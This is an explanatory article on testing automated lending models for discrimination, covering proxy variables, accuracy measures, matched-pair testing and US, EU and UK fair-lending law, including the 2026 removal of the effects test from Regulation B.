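# Fairness testing of automated lending decisions: what the law requires and what statistical measures can show

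## How automated lending works and what a fairness test examines

Automated lending uses statistical models to decide who receives credit, how much and at what price. A model uses data about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay, and the lender applies rules to that estimate to make an offer or refuse. Lenders have worked in roughly this way since the middle of the twentieth century, when points-based scorecards began to replace branch managers' judgement. Some lenders now use machine learning, in which software searches records of many past loans for patterns that link applicants' data to repayment, including patterns that no analyst specified.

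The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending, and equality laws in the EU and the UK also apply to lenders. These laws restrict or forbid treating people differently because of protected characteristics, such as race, sex or age. A fairness test checks whether a lending model treats or affects protected groups differently, through its inputs, its decisions or its errors.

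### How many lenders use machine learning for credit

Headline figures on AI in banking cover far more than lending. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92%. It lists credit scoring as one use, along with fraud detection and drafting meeting minutes, but gives no separate share for it.

The number is much smaller for credit alone. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten made up about 67% of all the large banks that had reported such a system in production, which implies a total of about 15. The ECB's 2024 data covered 110 large banks, so roughly one in seven used AI for credit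 scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that the share rose between 2023 and 2024. The paper also noted that any such count is uncertain because it is unsettled whether logistic regression, the standard technique behind traditional scorecards, qualifies as AI under EU law.

The British figures have the same limitation as the EBA's. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered 196 firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 86% of them used AI for some purpose, compared with 75% in 2024. No more than 9% used or expected to use AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes.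 That figure does not show how many British loans are decided automatically, because a scoring model with a cut-off can approve a loan without being an agent in this sense.

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a higher figure for credit, with 54% of industry respondents reporting AI use in credit risk modelling. The survey covers firms worldwide and appears to count pilot projects, so the share of large euro-area banks running such systems in production could still be much lower.

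In the United States, the main attraction of machine learning is its accuracy. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, found in simulations that machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% at risk thresholds mainstream lenders would probably use. That would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages at 2023 volumes, according to a summary of FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*, published in April 2026. The summary attributes slower adoption, particularly at small and mid-sized banks, to uncertainty about what regulators expect.

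### One application, step by step

Suppose an applicant asks an online lender for a $10,000 loan, repayable in a single payment after a year. The lender first collects the applicant's income and employment details from the application form, existing debts and missed payments from a credit bureau, and sometimes bank transaction records.

The model converts these data into an estimated probability of default. Definitions of default vary among lenders, but a common one is a payment 90 days late. A traditional model gives each input a weight and adds up the results. The banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used models made of decision trees, which sort applicants through sequences of yes-or-no questions, so the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. None of these banks used generative AI for credit scoring. If the estimate for this applicant is 8%, the lender expects eight defaults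 among every hundred people with the same estimate.

Price and cut-off follow from that number. Let *p* be the probability of default and *r* the interest rate. Assume that each dollar lent costs the lender 6 cents in funding and administration, and that the lender recovers 40 cents of each dollar it lends to someone who defaults. It breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + 0.4*p* = 1.06.

With *p* at 8%, the break-even rate is 11.7%. If the lender will not charge anyone more than 15%, the same equation gives a cut-off of 12%, the highest risk the lender can accept. The lender refuses an applicant with an estimate of 13% and, in the United States, also sends an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons.

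An error in the risk estimate can change an applicant's interest rate even when it doesn't change the lending decision. If the model had estimated this applicant's risk at 10% instead of 8%, the lender would still have approved the loan, but at a rate of 13.3%, which adds about $159 in interest. A lender whose model overstates one group's risk therefore overcharges some members of that group and turns others away.

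At the banks in the ECB workshops, AI generally supported a human decision-maker, except for small retail loans, where the process was often fully automatic. Banks meant different things by a "human in the loop", and in some cases the person only explained the decision to customers who asked.

Over the following year the applicant repays or defaults, and the lender adds the outcome to its file of past loans. Developers periodically fit a new model to that file. Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment. This makes fairness testing easier, because the model stays the same between versions. But the mix of applicants may change, and a model that passed a test on last year's applicants can then produce different results.

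### The missing repayment records

The lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. For the people it refuses, it has a record of the application and the decision but not of whether they would have repaid. Some of them would have, but the lender cannot tell which from its own records.

A hypothetical lender illustrates how much this leaves unknown. It receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and approves 700. Exactly 5% of approved applicants in each group default, so the model looks even-handed on that evidence. The lender does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the last two rows of the table give the range of possible values, from all of them repaying to all of them defaulting.

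| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 480 (80%) | 220 (55%) |
| Defaults among the approved | 24 (5%) | 11 (5%) |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 120 | 180 |
| Possible default rate among all applicants | 4% to 24% | 3% to 48% |
| Possible share of good payers whom the lender refused | 0% to 21% | 0% to 46% |

The default rate among all applicants in a group is the group's base rate, the share who would default if everyone received a loan. It can also be stated as the share who would repay. Base rates matter because a lender that approves fewer people from group B will usually reply that group B carries more risk. The records in this example are consistent with group B carrying more risk, but also with it carrying less. The extremes are unlikely, since any useful model refuses more future defaulters than random refusals would, but the records alone do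 not show where in the range the true base rate lies.

The lack of repayment data for refused applicants affects every kind of fairness test to some degree. Comparing approval rates does not require repayment data, but testing whether a difference in risk accounts for the difference in approvals does, as does checking whether a particular input predicts default well enough to justify its use. Comparisons of wrongful refusals are affected most, because they concern the people whose outcomes are missing.

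Lenders can partly make up for not knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. They can check credit bureau data to see how those applicants handled loans from other lenders, estimate the missing outcomes statistically, or approve a small random sample of people below the usual standard and see whether they repay. Only the random sample gives direct evidence about the whole refused group, and it costs the lender money in defaults. Some US banks use a machine learning model to take a "second look" at applications that a traditional model has declined, which FinRegLab describes as a way to gain confidence in the newer technique. Second looks also produce repayment records for some of these applicants, but only those the new model rated as safe, who are likely to repay more often than refused applicants as a whole would.

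### How lenders measure accuracy

The usual measure of a credit model's accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, where a higher score means a safer borrower. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every repayer above every defaulter has an AUC of 1.

In a hypothetical example, a model estimates the probability of default for six borrowers. The four who repaid had estimates of 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%, and the two who defaulted had estimates of 5% and 15%. Pairing each repayer with each defaulter gives eight pairs. The model ranks all four repayers as safer than the defaulter at 15%, but only two as safer than the defaulter at 5%. It ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

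AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If the model doubled every estimate, the AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a cut-off of 12% would refuse three of the six borrowers instead of one, including two who repaid. A model can therefore have the same AUC for two groups and still overstate the risk of one of them. The gap in the records also affects AUC, because lenders ordinarily compute it on people they approved, and a model that ranks approved borrowers well may do worse at ranking all applicants.

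### Inputs, decisions and errors

The simplest test of a model's inputs checks whether race, sex or another protected characteristic is among the variables. A fuller test also looks for proxies, which are inputs, or combinations of inputs, that stand in for a protected characteristic. An analyst can read the list of variables and their weights in a traditional scorecard, but the list is less useful for a model made of hundreds of decision trees, since several variables that look harmless individually may together identify a group.

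A test of decisions compares approval rates, loan amounts and interest rates across groups. At the invented lender, the test would start with the approval rates of 80% and 55%. The tester must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. The comparison doesn't show why the groups' results differ.

A test of errors compares how often the model wrongly refuses or wrongly approves people in each group. Refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant, while lending to someone who defaults costs the lender money and can also leave the borrower worse off. This is the most demanding kind of test because the tester needs linked data on group membership, decisions and outcomes.

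The three kinds of test can give different results. The invented lender could remove every protected characteristic from its model and still approve 80% of one group and 55% of the other. One reason is that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which the US Department of Justice issued with other federal agencies, warns of this and adds that datasets that are unrepresentative or incorporate historical bias can skew a system's results. It also warns that sometimes even the developer doesn't know how a model works inside, which makes it harder to establish whether the model is fair.

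### Why lenders test

Four bodies of rules give lenders reasons to test for fairness. Anti-discrimination law, such as ECOA in the United States and equality legislation in the EU and the UK, prohibits lenders from disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. It also prohibits neutral rules with unjustified unequal effects, to an extent that varies by country. Data-protection law, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, requires lenders to process personal data fairly and to provide information and safeguards when a significant decision about someone is fully automated. AI regulation, especially the EU's AI Act, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, documentation and human oversight, including checks for bias. Under bank supervision, regulators routinely inspect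 banks, whether or not anyone has complained, and require them to validate their models independently, document them and monitor them in use.

Supervisors address fairness indirectly, since their rules on models exist mainly to stop banks from relying on bad predictions. But an ECB supervisor said in a February 2026 speech that AI was no longer only a matter of model risk in the narrow sense and increasingly affected conduct and compliance risk, either of which could cover a discriminatory lending model. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, an April 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, refers to the Bank's existing principles for managing model risk. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives firms examples of good and poor practice. The ECB has told banks that it will not assess their compliance with the AI Act, because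 other bodies are responsible for that.

Most of the legal argument depends on two concepts from anti-discrimination law. The first is disparate treatment, the US term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The nearest EU and UK term is direct discrimination.

Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements ECOA, called it the "effects test" before a rule change in 2026. EU and UK law use the term indirect discrimination for a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

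Correcting a disparate impact can create disparate treatment. The invented lender could close the gap between 80% and 55% by setting a more lenient cut-off for group B. Some applicants with the same estimated risk would then receive different decisions because of their group, and a refused applicant from group A could complain of disparate treatment.

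## Using a protected characteristic, openly or through a proxy

ECOA's ban on disparate treatment covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under federal consumer credit law. A stricter cut-off for women is an obvious violation. A scorecard that gives men extra points is very likely one too, even if the men in the lender's records repaid more often. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because the lender uses a group trait to guess at something it cannot observe about the individual. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) explains that the accuracy of the guess is no defence.

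A claimant has to show that the characteristic influenced the decision, but not that the lender was hostile to the group. Sometimes the evidence is direct, such as a model that includes sex as a variable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, also counts an improper question about marital status as direct evidence that the lender may have considered it. More often the claimant has to point to similar applicants whom the lender treated better, or show that the lender's stated reason is a pretext. When the CFPB revised the regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), industry commenters asked it to declare that statistical imbalances alone could never prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts.

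Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a variable, as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Gillis doubts that a machine learning model could meet this condition, because nobody assigns the weights in advance and the weight on age may not reflect its true contribution to the prediction.

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. The comparison can be with a real or hypothetical person. Once the claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the lender has to prove there was none. Lenders may consider age when they assess risk, if they rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination by race or sex in access to services. For other characteristics,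 protection in consumer credit depends largely on national law.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied such a national law to credit scoring in March 2018, in case 216/2017. A man had applied for credit to buy building materials online. The company refused him because of a statistical score that used his sex, first language, age and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. The applicant had no record of payment defaults, and the company had not looked at his income. The company acknowledged that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination and ordered the company to stop or face a penalty of €100,000.

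The company's admission made this an easy case. The score used the protected characteristics, and changing one of them would have changed the result. A lender that wants to avoid the same outcome will usually start by removing them from its score.

### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card credit limit was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but the bank's reply alone could not have shown this, because other inputs can reveal a characteristic that the lender has removed.

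Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 past borrowers, half of them women. It deletes the field for sex and keeps two inputs, the type of phone the borrower used to apply and whether they applied during the day or in the evening.

| Phone and time of application | Women | Men | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, day | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Android, evening | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| iPhone, day | 50 | 200 | 20% |
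| iPhone, evening | 200 | 50 | 80% |

Neither phone type nor time of application predicts a borrower's sex on its own. Half of the Android users are women, and so are half of the people who applied during the day. An analyst who checked the inputs one at a time would pass both, but together they predict a borrower's sex correctly 80% of the time.

Suppose that 4% of the women and 8% of the men default, and that phone and time of day are related to repayment only through their connection with sex. Neither input would improve a simple scorecard, which gives each input its own points. A model built from decision trees can combine the two inputs, and would estimate a 4.8% risk for the two combinations that are mostly women and 7.2% for the two that are mostly men. With the costs assumed in the earlier loan example, the break-even interest rates are 9.3% and 11.1%.

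Men would pay about 1.1 percentage points more than women on average, or $108 on a one-year loan of $10,000. If the lender had used sex openly, the gap would have been 3.0 points. Removing sex as an input therefore leaves about a third of the gap in this example. It also means that one woman in five pays the higher rate because her phone and the hour of her application resemble those of most men.

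Real data usually contain many weak clues to a protected characteristic rather than one combination that identifies it. Gillis measured how well such clues predict age and marital status, using the Boston Fed's records of mortgage applications, which mostly hold traditional information about the borrower and the loan. She removed age and used the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was above or below the area's median age. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. For marital status it was 0.9. A lender that also holds shopping or phone records could probably predict these characteristics more accurately.

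These results show that the information is available to a model, but a model will use it only if it helps predict default. Gillis thinks the danger is greatest when the characteristic itself is closely related to repayment, as age may be. When the characteristic stands in for something else, such as wealth, better data on wealth should make the characteristic less useful.

### Gillis's case against input rules

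Gillis calls the belief that controlling a model's inputs can make its decisions non-discriminatory the "input fallacy". She considers three versions: deleting protected characteristics, deleting their proxies as well, and allowing only inputs approved in advance.

She objects to deleting protected characteristics because a model can recover them and because deletion can widen the gap between groups. She imagines a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, in a society where ability is equally common in all racial groups but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Not having attended college is then weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower. A model without race has to treat college attendance the same way for everyone, so it overstates the risk of minority borrowers. In her simulation, adding race brought the two groups' predicted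 risks closer together. She does not claim that this always happens, and whether a lender may lawfully use race in this way is a separate question.

To delete proxies, a lender must first define them. A broad definition, covering any input that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, may force the lender to drop income and credit history, which are central to ordinary underwriting. Hardly any input meets the narrower definition of having no predictive value except as a stand-in for the characteristic. Even a postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race, may help predict default because it reflects local house prices. Gillis also removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it, which narrowed but did not close the gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables gives everyone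 more similar predictions.

An approved list of inputs gives regulators more control, but someone has to decide what belongs on it. Gillis discusses a proposal by Bartlett and colleagues that splits each input into the part that predicts creditworthiness and the remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the input. Gillis suspects that even traditional inputs would fail this test. A list confined to traditional inputs also excludes newer data, such as rent payments, that could help people without a conventional credit history.

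Gillis proposes that regulators test a model's outcomes instead. They would run the lender's pricing model on a set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers received similar prices and whether the gaps between groups were larger or smaller than under the lender's previous method. She deliberately leaves open how large a gap would count as discrimination.

The Boston records contain no defaults, so she simulated them from lenders' past rejections and adjusted the totals to match public default statistics. Her figures for gaps in predicted risk therefore illustrate what can happen rather than measure what any real lender does. Her results on age and marital status don't have this weakness because they don't depend on default data.

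There is still a good case for input rules. Gillis concedes that a lender can withhold a protected characteristic from a computer but not from a loan officer who has met the applicant, and that an inspector can enforce the rule by reading the documentation. A ban on using sex also has value regardless of how large a gap between men and women remains. The Finnish applicant had a grievance because the company marked him down for being a man, and he would have had it even if men and women had been approved at equal rates.

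Outcome testing also requires a judgement about inputs. Before a regulator can check that similar borrowers receive similar prices, it must decide what makes them similar. If it counts income but not postcode, it has made much the same judgement as a regulator that writes a list of approved inputs. The sensible conclusion is narrower than Gillis's title suggests. Inspecting the inputs can prove that a lender used a protected characteristic, but it cannot prove that a complex model did not use a substitute.

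### Proxies under the 2026 Regulation B

US regulators now tie the treatment of proxies to intent. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed the effects test from Regulation B and rewrote comment 6(a)-2 in the regulation's official commentary. Its effective date was July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026).

Under the new comment, ECOA prohibits a practice that is neutral on its face only if its criteria function as proxies for protected characteristics and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of those characteristics. A claimant must therefore prove both that a criterion works as a proxy and that this intention existed. The wording also applies to a proxy that a lender chooses to favour a group.

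A lender would violate the law most clearly if it wanted fewer customers of one religion and therefore refused applicants who shop at certain stores. The phone example is much harder because nobody set out to sort borrowers by sex. The lender removed sex from the data, and the software found a combination of inputs that happened to reveal it. If nobody at the lender ever notices, the model uses a proxy with no apparent intention behind it, and under the comment, ECOA does not cover the model. Laws that prohibit discriminatory effects may still cover it.

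Suppose instead that the lender's own reviewers discover what the combination does, and the lender keeps it because it makes the model more profitable. A claimant could argue that the lender is now knowingly applying a proxy. The CFPB gave this argument some support elsewhere in the rule, where it described reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour, but it was discussing punitive damages, not proxies.

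The lender would reply that it wanted profit and was indifferent to applicants' sex. It could cite *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case in which the US Supreme Court held that knowing a decision would harm women was not enough to show discriminatory intent. The decision-maker had to have acted because of that harm, not merely in spite of it.

On the invented facts, the claimant has a reasonable answer: the combination predicts default only by revealing sex, so all of the extra profit comes from sorting men from women. A real lender would rarely face such clear evidence. It could usually argue that phone type also reflects income and that it kept the input for that reason, and that argument would probably succeed under the comment.

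Opponents of the rule argued to the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when a decision comes from an AI model. The agency answered that ECOA would still cover proxies and pretexts, that liability for effects could burden developers whose models expand access to credit, and that any remaining gap was Congress's choice. The first point does not help an applicant harmed by a proxy that nobody chose. The revised commentary also keeps the statement that credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. That is a fair description of a scorecard with a dozen known inputs, but a much less safe assumption about a model that builds its own combinations of inputs.

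The intent requirement may also discourage lenders from testing for proxies, because a lender that finds one and keeps using it has created evidence against itself. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance with ECOA. The agency replied that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

In the UK, good intentions are not a defence to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council had only meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination against a man of 61, because pension age itself depended on sex. A combination of inputs to a lending model that identifies sex 80% of the time is a less exact proxy,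 so a claimant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination instead.

### Matched-pair testing

A matched-pair test compares two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic. In the traditional version, two trained testers with similar finances approach the same lender and record how its staff treat them. The CFPB published a pilot study of this kind on small-business lending in November 2024 and warned readers not to generalise the findings to the wider market or to particular lenders.

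With software, the tester can copy an application, change one field and submit both versions. Suppose they do this with 1,000 applications, listing the applicant as white in one copy and Black in the other. The system gives both copies the same answer in 950 pairs, approves only the white applicant in 40 and approves only the Black applicant in 10, so the approval gap is 3 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 50 pairs with different answers should divide roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

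If changing only the protected characteristic changes the result, that is strong evidence of disparate treatment. But if the model never receives the characteristic, changing it cannot alter the result. The phone model would therefore pass a matched-pair test for sex while charging men more on average. To expose the proxy, the tester would also have to change the phone or the time of application, and the two applicants would then differ in more than their sex.

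The method is more useful for testing language models, which read ordinary text and can react to a stated race or to clues such as a name. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Donald Bowen and colleagues, 2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and varied the applicant's race and credit score to produce 6,000 test applications. The study asked several language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

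White applicants were 8.5% more likely to be approved than Black applicants with the same finances. The gap was wider at a low credit score of 640, where the models approved about 95% of white applicants and less than 80% of Black applicants. Black applicants needed a score roughly 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as white applicants. When the researchers told the models to use no bias, the approval gap disappeared, but some of the difference in interest rates remained.

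These figures come from models that are now several generations old. The setting was also artificial, because the researchers stated each applicant's race, which a lender following Regulation B would not do in an ordinary loan application. The effect of the extra instruction is probably the more lasting finding. If one sentence can remove a gap in approvals, another change in wording might bring it back, so a lender would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

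## Unequal effects without intent: what the law still prohibits

A lending model can disadvantage a protected group even if nobody at the lender intended it to. Under the US theory of disparate impact, the lender can still be liable.

Until July 2026, Regulation B applied this theory to every kind of credit. Federal regulators now accept it, at most, for housing loans. For other loans, a borrower has to rely on state law or persuade a court that the federal regulator has misread ECOA.

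### The three-step test

Disparate impact began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department until 1965. It then required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for jobs in its better departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company could not show that the diploma or the tests predicted how well anyone would do the work. White employees hired before the requirements were doing the same work satisfactorily without having met them.

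The Supreme Court held that federal employment law prohibits requirements like these, whatever the employer's motive, unless they are related to the job. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), it added that even if a test is job-related, a worker can win by showing that another method would serve the employer without the same racial effect.

The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, applied this "effects test" to credit in 1977. Commentary that the Board added in 1985 set out how a claim works:

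1. The claimant shows that a particular practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a practice with less disparity would meet that need as well.

The commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a lender that requires an income of at least $40,000 and approves everyone who meets that requirement. It approves 600 women and 800 men. The income rule causes a gap of 20 percentage points, so the lender must justify the rule. The lender shows that 5% of the people it approves default, and that applicants with lower incomes default much more often.

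The claimant then proposes a limit on debt payments as a share of income. This rule would approve 700 women and 780 men, also with a default rate of 5%. The lender would make 80 more loans, and the gap would fall to 8 points. The lender would lose unless the new rule had some other serious drawback.

Real claimants rarely have such good evidence. The lender holds the data, and nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. So the claimant would have to estimate the 5% default rate under the new rule, at least in part, and the lender could dispute the estimate.

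### The causation requirement

The Supreme Court extended disparate impact liability to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), by a 5–4 vote. A Texas agency distributed tax credits to developers of low-income housing. It approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly tenants in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for 37.4% of those in areas that were at least 90% white. A charity that helped Black families move to the suburbs argued that this pattern reinforced segregation.

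The Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects without intent, but added a "robust causality requirement". A claimant who relies on a statistical disparity must identify a policy of the defendant that caused it. When the case went back to the trial court, the charity could not identify such a policy, and the court dismissed the claim in 2016.

If a lender approves 80% of one group and 55% of another, the gap alone does not prove a violation. With a traditional scorecard, the claimant can point to one input and calculate how many applicants it pushed below the cut-off. With a model made of hundreds of decision trees, there may be no single input that explains the gap, and the claimant would have to challenge the model as a whole. In 1991, Congress allowed such challenges in employment cases when the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. Neither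 ECOA nor the Fair Housing Act has a matching provision, although a court could reasonably treat a lender's choice of model as a policy.

### The 2026 repeal of the effects test

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability.

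The CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B that November. It received about 64,500 comments, and most types of commenters, including state attorneys general and consumer groups, opposed the change. On April 22, 2026, the agency published the rule as proposed, and it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test.

The agency's main argument is about ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in other statutes, it has usually pointed to words about consequences. Federal employment law prohibits practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA makes it unlawful for a creditor "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic, but has no such phrase about consequences.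 The Federal Reserve Board relied only on congressional committee reports when it adopted the effects test.

Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which governs mortgage lending, poses a difficulty for the agency. It prohibits discrimination in much the same terms as ECOA and does not mention effects either, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers them. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that section 805 contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes. The distinction is fair, but it relies heavily on an exemption that Congress added years after it passed the original Act.

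Opponents also argue from the text. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that *Griggs* itself used "on the basis of" to describe barriers with discriminatory effects. The agency convincingly replies that the statute in *Griggs* used "because of", and that the Court treated the two phrases as equivalent.

The legislative history gives the rule's opponents better evidence. A Senate report of 1976 stated that courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB itself records that Congress re-enacted the whole of ECOA that year, so the report accompanied the statute now in force. This weakens the objection, made by some supporters of the rule, that Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years before the report. Bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination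 also failed in 1995 and 1997, but the CFPB gives these failures little weight because a later Congress may leave a law alone for many reasons.

As opponents point out, courts have long read ECOA to cover effects, but few appeal courts have examined the question closely. In *Miller v. American Express Co.* (1982), the company had cancelled a widow's card under a policy of closing supplementary accounts when the main cardholder died. The Ninth Circuit held that she did not have to prove intent to discriminate. The Fifth Circuit also accepted effects claims under ECOA, but the Supreme Court later vacated that judgment for other reasons. The D.C. and Sixth Circuits assumed that such claims were possible without deciding. By contrast, nine appeal courts had accepted effects claims under the Fair Housing Act before Congress amended it in 1988.

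The agency also raised the constitutional concern that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race. Commenters replied that the agency had given no examples of this and that lenders, unlike universities, do not have a fixed number of places to fill.

ECOA's history and purpose favour the old reading, but there is a serious textual argument for the new one. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and the conservative majority may well side with the agency.

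### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a community-lending group and two companies that test lending models for bias sued over the rule in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. The two companies claim that they have lost work and that lenders have cut back on testing since the rule. The plaintiffs also object to the agency's procedure, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving, and argue that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule.

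They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that both sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial and that the last written argument is due on January 12, 2027.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, in the federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), says the suit challenges the same three parts of the rule: those on the effects test, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The NCLC represents the plaintiffs alongside the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the case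 as widening the legal battle. The two suits are before trial courts with different appeal courts above them, so the decisions could conflict.

A borrower can bring an effects claim under ECOA now, without waiting for either case, and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts decide for themselves what a statute means and do not defer to an agency's reading.

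Even a successful challenge might not make lenders liable for what they do in the meantime. ECOA protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender sued over a decision from August 2026 would almost certainly rely on this protection. It is less clear whether the protection covers a lender that only stopped testing, because Regulation B contains no instruction to stop.

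### Home loans under the Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 still allows borrowers to challenge unequal effects in housing credit. It covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home and loans secured on one, such as home equity lines of credit. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. It does not cover age or marital status, so an older applicant challenging a mortgage model that works badly for pensioners would have to rely on ECOA or state law.

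The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on disparate impact under the Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that claims remain available despite the proposal, and this must be right, because HUD cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. The regulation sets out what each side has to prove, though, so repeal would leave judges to work this out from the Court's opinion, which gives little detail.

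Older civil rights statutes do not prohibit unintentional unequal effects in other kinds of credit. The 1866 ban on racial discrimination in contracts applies to credit cards, car loans and student loans, but only when the lender discriminates intentionally.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Massachusetts used state law to act against a student lender, Earnest Operations, over the effects of its scoring model. Earnest paid the state $2.5 million to settle, so no court has tested the facts. The settlement document, the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, records that Earnest denied the allegations.

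The main allegation about the model concerned the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes and which measures the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a sub-score based on their college's rate, and the sub-score affected both approval and price. According to the state, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points. Earnest stopped using the variable in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

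The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor holders of a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. Earnest applied the rule before assessing whether applicants could repay. The state alleged that this created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin. Earnest ended the rule in June 2023.

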